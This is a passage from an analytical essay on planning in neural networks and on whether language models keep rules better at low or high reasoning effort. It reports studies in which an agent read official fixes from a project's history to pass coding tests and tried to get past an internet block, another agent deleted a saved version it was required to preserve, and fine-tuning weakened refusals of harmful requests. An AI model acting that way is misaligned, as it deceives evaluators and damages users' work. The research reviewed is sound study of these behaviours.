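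Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network builds its routes. The network stores routes in grids of activations, most of which each represent one direction of movement. One set of connections extends the routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These connections encode where each push takes a box, so they form part of a model of the game. When a route runs into a wall, negative values from the wall spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route emerge. If two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

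The researchers tested this account by erasing what the 59 grids that store routes had carried over from earlier moves, which reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of route grids does not fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

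This is stronger evidence of outcome search than the chess studies provide, because the researchers could follow the agent as it built and replaced routes. But the agent's goal is itself stored. The agent sees the board but gets no input specifying what counts as success. Bush and colleagues saw it change its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. But if the designers changed the reward so that boxes had to stay off the targets, it would presumably keep planning routes to the targets until they retrained it. A rat that stops pressing a lever as soon as the food becomes repellent is more flexible in this respect.

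The agent does a fixed amount of computation for each move, but not for a whole level. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the plan they decoded from its activations predicted its later actions more accurately. The agent became able to solve more levels with this extra time at about the same point in training as the plans appeared. In an earlier study that Taufeeque and colleagues cite, showing an agent of this kind a level's first image ten times improved its solve rate by 4.7 per cent.

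An agent can also give itself more time to compute. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra computation before a move that mattered, and that training encouraged this. A language model that writes out its reasoning similarly gets more computation than a single forward pass provides.

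These findings may not extend to every network, because training won't necessarily produce an algorithm even when a network has room for one. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but say it is unknown whether agents in general learn to plan. Sandmann and colleagues cite research by Nikankin and others (2025), which found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a general method.

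### A network that pays for looking ahead

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a network that, unlike Leela and the Sokoban agents, must choose at each decision between acting and running a simulation that takes a set amount of time. The network has 20 seconds to find a hidden goal in a small maze and then return to it as often as possible, starting from a new random place each time. A step takes 400 milliseconds, and a simulation, called a rollout, takes 120.

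In a rollout, the network simulates up to eight steps, choosing them with its current policy and predicting their results with a learned model of the maze. It then receives the simulated route as input, along with a prediction of whether the route reached the goal. A rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a real step, so it is worth running if it shortens the journey by more than that on average. Keramati and colleagues' theory of planning involves the same trade-off. The designers built in the ability to run rollouts, but the network had to learn when to use it.

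After training, about 30 per cent of the network's decisions were rollouts. Every 100 decisions included about 3.6 seconds of simulation and 28 seconds of movement, so the network spent roughly 11 per cent of its time looking ahead. It looked ahead more often at the start of a journey and when it was far from the goal. When Jensen and colleagues prevented rollouts, the network collected fewer rewards. It also did worse when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing, so it had learned when looking ahead was useful.

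In another test, the researchers made the network run a set number of rollouts just after it first found the goal. The return journey became shorter with each additional rollout, up to at least 15. But 15 rollouts take as long as four and a half steps, so finding a shorter route can take more time than it saves. The improvement was much smaller when the researchers withheld the results of the rollouts, so it came mainly from the simulated routes rather than the extra processing.

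The network has one policy, which it can act on immediately or first improve with a rollout. It becomes more likely to take a rollout's first step if the rollout reaches the goal, and less likely if it fails. Most theories of arbitration in people instead suppose a switch between a habit system and a planning system. Jensen and colleagues also gave the maze to 94 people, who tended to think longer where the network was more likely to run a rollout. The correlation was weak, at 0.19, and fell to 0.07 after the researchers allowed for the distance to the goal.

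*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a network that also chooses what to evaluate. In one task, it picked the best of two or three snacks. Each time it evaluated a snack, it received a rough estimate of the snack's value and incurred a small penalty. It learned to evaluate the snacks whose value estimates were less certain and, when there were three, to stop evaluating the one that seemed worst. In a task that required planning several steps ahead, its strategy resembled best-first search, which extends the most promising route found so far.

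Both networks kept simulating outcomes despite the penalty, but learned to do so selectively. They saved computation by skipping possibilities that were unlikely to change the decision, rather than by changing their goal.

### What a test of prohibitions would need

None of these studies compares learning a prohibition with learning an outcome goal. The networks learned to win at chess, put boxes on targets, reach a place in a maze or choose a good snack, and none was trained to avoid an action regardless of its result.

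Walls in Sokoban are the closest example to a rule against certain actions. A network that represents walls as negative values might represent forbidden squares the same way, and its search would then drop any route that crossed one. This would filter actions at every step of the search with very little extra computation. But a box can't pass through a wall, whereas the agent could cross a forbidden square and would sometimes get a better result by doing so.

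Jensen and colleagues' maze could be adapted to make the comparison. Suppose some squares are red, and stepping on one during training always leads to a loss a few steps later. A network could learn never to enter red squares, or to predict the loss and avoid that. The researchers could train many networks with different penalties for each rollout, then test them in mazes where they can see that the red squares are harmless and offer a shorter route. If networks trained with larger penalties avoided the red squares more often, the penalty would have made their behaviour more rule-like. The researchers would still have to find out whether those networks had learned a constraint or had only cached the habit of avoiding a loss. They could test this by giving the networks penalty-free rollouts that show the shorter route is safe, and checking whether they take it.

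## Do language models keep rules better when they reason less?

Language models follow simple formatting instructions somewhat better when they reason less, but they refuse harmful requests more reliably when they reason more, at least when the harm is hard to spot. Comparing a model's behavior at low and high reasoning effort roughly tests the analogy with habit and planning. If a model stores its rules as habits and pursues outcomes by planning, it should keep rules more reliably at low effort, because more reasoning gives it more chances to discover that breaking a rule would help it get the outcome it is pursuing.

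The reasoning-effort setting changes how much computation a finished model uses, whereas a penalty on computation during training changes what the model learns. If a model keeps a rule better at low effort, its quick responses follow the rule, but it may have learned them for reasons unrelated to saving computation. Some developers also vary the token penalty by effort level, so a model may have learned different behaviour for low effort, not just shorter reasoning.

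A lower reasoning setting does not guarantee less computation. Sun and colleagues compared settings on tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting. With reasoning switched off, the model averaged 21.5 turns per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. It reasoned less on each turn but needed more turns, and on each one it had to process the growing record of earlier turns.

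### Simple instructions can get lost

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 14 models on 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning AI three times. Each model answered once directly and once after an instruction to reason step by step. With reasoning, 13 of the 14 models met a smaller share of the requirements. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent. Two of the strongest models fell by less than one point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 90.6 to 90.2 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2 to 84.3.

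The researchers read the answers and found that reasoning helped with requirements that take some working out, such as using the letter q six times or writing exactly 15 capitalized words. It hurt when a model focused on the content and overlooked a word limit, or added a comment to an answer that was supposed to contain only a quotation.

In these failures, the model seems to overlook the rule, much as the commuter forgets her errand, rather than break it to get a better result as a planner might. A model gains little by exceeding a word limit. Unlike the commuter, who is driving from habit, the model overlooks the limit after a long stretch of reasoning.

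In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 reasoning models 420 mathematics problems with added requirements, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met every requirement in only 50.7 per cent of its answers. In the three models examined more closely, answers that followed longer reasoning met fewer requirements. Difficulty could explain this pattern, because models tend to reason for longer about harder problems, and the 23 models also met fewer requirements on those problems.

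The researchers varied how long one small model reasoned about the same problems by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its answers met fewer requirements the more often they did this.

A second experiment suggests that length is not the whole explanation. This time the researchers added "Wait" and then repeated the requirements just before the answer. The reasoning became slightly longer, yet the share of Qwen3-32B's answers that met every requirement rose from 43.8 to 59.3 per cent. The share of maths problems it solved fell from 70.0 to 63.8 per cent.

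A model can sometimes use extra computation to catch its own mistakes. When Li and colleagues asked 13 models to review their reasoning and answers, seven scored higher than when they answered directly, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet (92.1 per cent) and DeepSeek-V3 (88.3 per cent). On a second test with more complicated instructions, however, both Claude and DeepSeek scored lower with the review than when they answered directly.

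The researchers also trained a separate program to decide whether a model should reason about each prompt, a simple form of arbitration. On the first test, 11 of 13 models did better with this program than when they always reasoned, but only three did better than when they never reasoned. Reasoning was rarely worth the extra tokens for requirements this simple.

### A length limit during training

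One of Fu and colleagues' experiments comes closer to penalizing computation at runtime, because it varied computation during training. They trained versions of the small model further on ordinary mathematics problems, each with a different limit on response length. A response over the limit earned no reward, and the reward for any other response depended only on whether the answer was correct. They then tested each version on the problems with added requirements, and separately on mathematics.

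| Limit on each response in training | Answers that met every requirement | Accuracy on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

The model trained with the tightest limit followed instructions best and the one trained with the loosest limit followed them worst, which fits the idea that learning to reason briefly helps a model keep rules. But the difference was 20 answers out of 420, compliance did not fall steadily as the limit loosened, and the paper reports only one result for each limit. The tightest limit also made the model much worse at mathematics.

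Training neither rewarded the model for following formatting requirements nor gave it a reason to break them, so its better compliance was a side effect of shorter reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show a model choosing between a rule and a better outcome.

### Contributing to a group

Games in which players can help a group at their own expense seem to support the analogy more strongly. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to pay into a shared pool. The pool grows, and the players then split it equally, no matter how much each paid in.

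*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a version with four players in which the pool doubles, so each point a player contributes returns half a point to that player. Everyone does better if all four contribute than if nobody does, but each player does better still by keeping their own points and sharing what the others put in.

OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 per cent when it first reasoned through 15 steps. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. Li and Shirado compare this with an experiment in which people who decided faster were more likely to contribute, although researchers still dispute what that result means.

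The reasoning steps may have changed the model's goal as well as the amount of computation. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest". A model that follows such a step is obeying an instruction to be selfish rather than discovering through reasoning that selfishness benefits it.

Li and Shirado also compared four models with versions that reason before answering.

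| Model | Contributions in 100 trials without reasoning | Contributions in 100 trials with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

In the first three pairs, the reasoning version had different training, which could account for much of the difference. Claude is a better comparison because the same model was tested with reasoning off and on. Its contributions fell by only six in 100 when reasoning was on. In a simpler game, where one player decides how to divide money with another, Claude gave away 41 per cent without reasoning and 32 per cent with it. Reasoning made Claude less generous in both games, but by much less than the comparisons between different models suggest.

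*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a longer game in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pool, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. If all seven shared one pool, each contributed token returned 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to its contributor. Players could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

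Conventional models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. But the average contribution of o3-mini, another reasoning model, rose with effort across the three effort levels tested.

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Average contribution | Players giving 15 tokens or more | Players giving 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
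|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 10.7% | 0% | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 37.0 |

At high effort, the players split into a generous majority and a large minority that gave little or nothing. The players overall earned less than at low effort, even though they contributed more. One likely reason is that they relied more on punishment, which cost the punisher one token and the victim three.

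Comparing reasoning models with conventional ones suggests that reasoning reduces cooperation. Within o3-mini, however, more reasoning effort seems to increase average contributions but make players less alike. The o3-mini comparison isolates the effect of effort better, but it covers only one model.

Neither study told the players that they had to contribute, so a player that kept its tokens did not break a rule. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left norms and goals out of their instructions. The results could still fit the contrast between habit and planning, because GPT-4o's generosity may be a stored response to a familiar kind of question, and reasoning may replace it with a calculation of payoffs.

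The reasoning models did not necessarily pursue their own interests well, either. In Li and Shirado's ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. Li and Shirado told the players only that future interactions were uncertain, so the o1 players may have used their extra computation to work out the best choice for a single round, then repeated it without looking further ahead.

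### Looking up the answer

A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up solutions far more often at a higher effort setting. Sun and colleagues tested it on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent has to fix problems in real software projects. The project's stored history sometimes still contained the official fix. The model read that fix on 7 tasks (15.9 per cent) at low effort and 33 tasks (75.0 per cent) at extra-high effort.

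Sun and colleagues report no instruction against reading the project's history, which programmers consult in their ordinary work, and the test counted a copied fix as a success. Without a prohibition, the result shows that at high effort the model searches more widely for a way to reach its goal, not that it becomes more willing to break a rule.

The researchers then removed the history and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. The model still tried to find answers online on 9.1 per cent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 per cent at extra-high effort, but the block stopped it. A technical block is not an instruction, so these attempts do not show that the model would have ignored a stated ban.

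With the internet blocked, the number of tasks the agent solved fell from 34 to 26 at extra-high effort, but only from 27 to 26 at low effort. The higher setting's seven-task advantage disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from finding existing answers, though blocking the internet may also have cut off legitimate help. The agent attempted each task only once at each setting, so chance could account for a difference of a few tasks. The rise from 7 to 33 in the number of tasks on which it read the fix is much too large to attribute to chance.

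On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used more computation when it copied the official fix than when it only solved the problem. With reasoning switched off, the model fixed the fault from its description in 15 turns, at a cost of $0.19. At extra-high effort, it did the same work, then searched the history, replaced its own solution with the official one and confirmed that the two files matched, taking 27 turns in all and costing $1.00. Switching reasoning off kept the model from copying the official fix because looking for it was an extra step, not because the model had a rule against it.

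In another test, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, violated a requirement at maximum effort but passed at a lower setting. The task was to remove sensitive material from a project. At maximum effort, the model rewrote the project's history and deleted a saved version that the test required it to preserve. It checked its work more in that run, but none of the checks prevented the deletion. With only one run at each setting, the test shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

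### Noticing that a rule applies

The clearest evidence in favour of more reasoning comes from cases where the model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on requests whose harm had to be inferred from scattered information. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its share of safe responses from 72 to 92 per cent in short inputs and from 12 to 63 per cent in the longest.

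A model can't apply a rule against helping with harm until it recognizes the harm. The researchers examined the written reasoning of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and found that the model failed to recognize the harm in 72.7 per cent of responses at low effort and 13.0 per cent at high effort. The share of responses in which it noticed the harm and helped anyway, with a warning, fell from 20.3 to 10.0 per cent. Better recognition therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, although a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour.

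The study counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request, so some responses it counted as safe may have been incomplete answers rather than refusals. If models give more incomplete answers at low effort, this method understates the benefit of reasoning.

Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, also found that longer reasoning made responses safer. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, using rewards for safe answers and for keeping to a requested length. On 60 prompts designed to get around safeguards, both models became safer as reasoning length increased from 512 to 3,600 tokens.

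The same study also saved computation by storing the models' parameters less precisely. At a reasoning length of 512 tokens, reducing each parameter from 16 bits to four cut the share of safe responses from 40 to 10 per cent. Reducing it to eight bits lowered the share by only 3 to 7 percentage points. With 60 prompts, one changed response moves the score by 1.7 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The larger fall shows that a model can lose a trained safeguard when it has less computation, which would be surprising if the safeguard were a simple habit that needed almost no computation.

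A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still carry it out. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on harmless worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Afterwards, the 3-billion-parameter model carried out 20.3 per cent of 300 harmful requests, up from 10.0 per cent, and the 7-billion-parameter model carried out 25.3 per cent, up from 13.3 per cent.

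After the training, probes of the models' activations could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98 per cent accuracy, but they could no longer predict whether a model would refuse. The models seem to have kept the information needed to apply the rule but lost much of the tendency to act on it.

This experiment changed the models' training, not their effort setting, so it does not contradict the results from gpt-oss. The effect did not appear in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters or in models from two other developers.

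### Reasons before and after a choice

Moral dilemmas also test whether reasoning moves a model from rules towards outcomes. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose which of two people or groups to save. The model reasoned before choosing in one condition and explained its choice afterwards in the other.

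Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight about outcomes and eight about moral rules. Reasoning before the choice relied more on rules, and explanations afterwards relied more on outcomes. One would expect reasoning before the choice to favour outcomes if models applied rules quickly and needed more thought to weigh outcomes.

However, the study measured the reasons that models gave, and a model can cite a rule without following it. An explanation written after the choice may also just give the best argument for it, and the number of lives saved is an easy argument to make. The results also depend on the classification, which counted treating everyone equally, choosing at random and protecting the vulnerable as rule-based reasons. The judging model's labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of responses, but someone else might draw the line between rules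 and outcomes differently.

The models' reasons also varied with the type of dilemma. Models relied more on rules when the two groups were the same size, since neither choice would save more people, and more on outcomes when one group was larger. More capable models showed both tendencies more strongly, so greater capability did not favour one kind of moral reasoning overall.

### Why the results differ

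Some rules take more reasoning to apply than others. More reasoning can hardly improve the complaints agent's check for a forbidden command, and it can fill the agent's context with unrelated material. But if the rule forbids only unauthorised refunds, an agent at low effort may never discover that a refund is unauthorised. Word limits also take little reasoning to apply, while avoiding harm that a model has to infer takes more.

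Training also affects whether reasoning helps a model keep a rule. Balaji and colleagues rewarded safe answers at every reasoning length, and developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests. In those cases, a model that reasons longer has more opportunity to do what training rewarded.

Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model worse at following other instructions. In Fu, Gu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B met every formatting requirement in 16.0 per cent of its answers before reinforcement learning on mathematics and in 10.5 per cent afterwards. With a small added reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer, the figure after training was 14.5 per cent. The same reward made little difference in models that already specialized in mathematics.

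These two explanations are hard to separate because the rules that took more reasoning to apply were also the ones developers had trained models to keep. The studies also don't directly test the analogy's main prediction. A direct test would require an explicit prohibition, a benefit from breaking it, and measurements at several levels of reasoning effort.

The results also depend on how much reasoning it takes to find a forbidden method. Searching a project's history was extra work for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it seldom did so at low effort. But Wang and others reported in October 2025 that exploiting a loophole can take less reasoning than doing the intended task, so pressure to reason briefly can also favour breaking a rule.

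Suppose the complaints agent has no firm constraint and chooses whichever solution will please the customer most among those it has time to work out. An unauthorised refund takes 100 tokens to work out and would please the customer moderately. A replacement within the rules takes 2,000 tokens and would please them more. Giving away the company's money through gift cards takes 5,000 tokens and would please them most.

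| Tokens available | Solutions the agent can work out | Solution it chooses | Keeps the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Refund | Unauthorised refund | No |
| 3,000 | Refund, replacement | Replacement | Yes |
| 8,000 | Refund, replacement, gift cards | Gift cards | No |

A study that compared 500 tokens with 3,000 would find that more reasoning helps this agent keep the rule, while a study that compared 3,000 with 8,000 would find that it makes the agent less likely to keep it. The agent pursues the same outcome at all three token budgets. An agent with a constraint against giving away money without authorisation would reject both the refund and the gift cards, but it would need enough tokens to recognise that the constraint covers gift cards.
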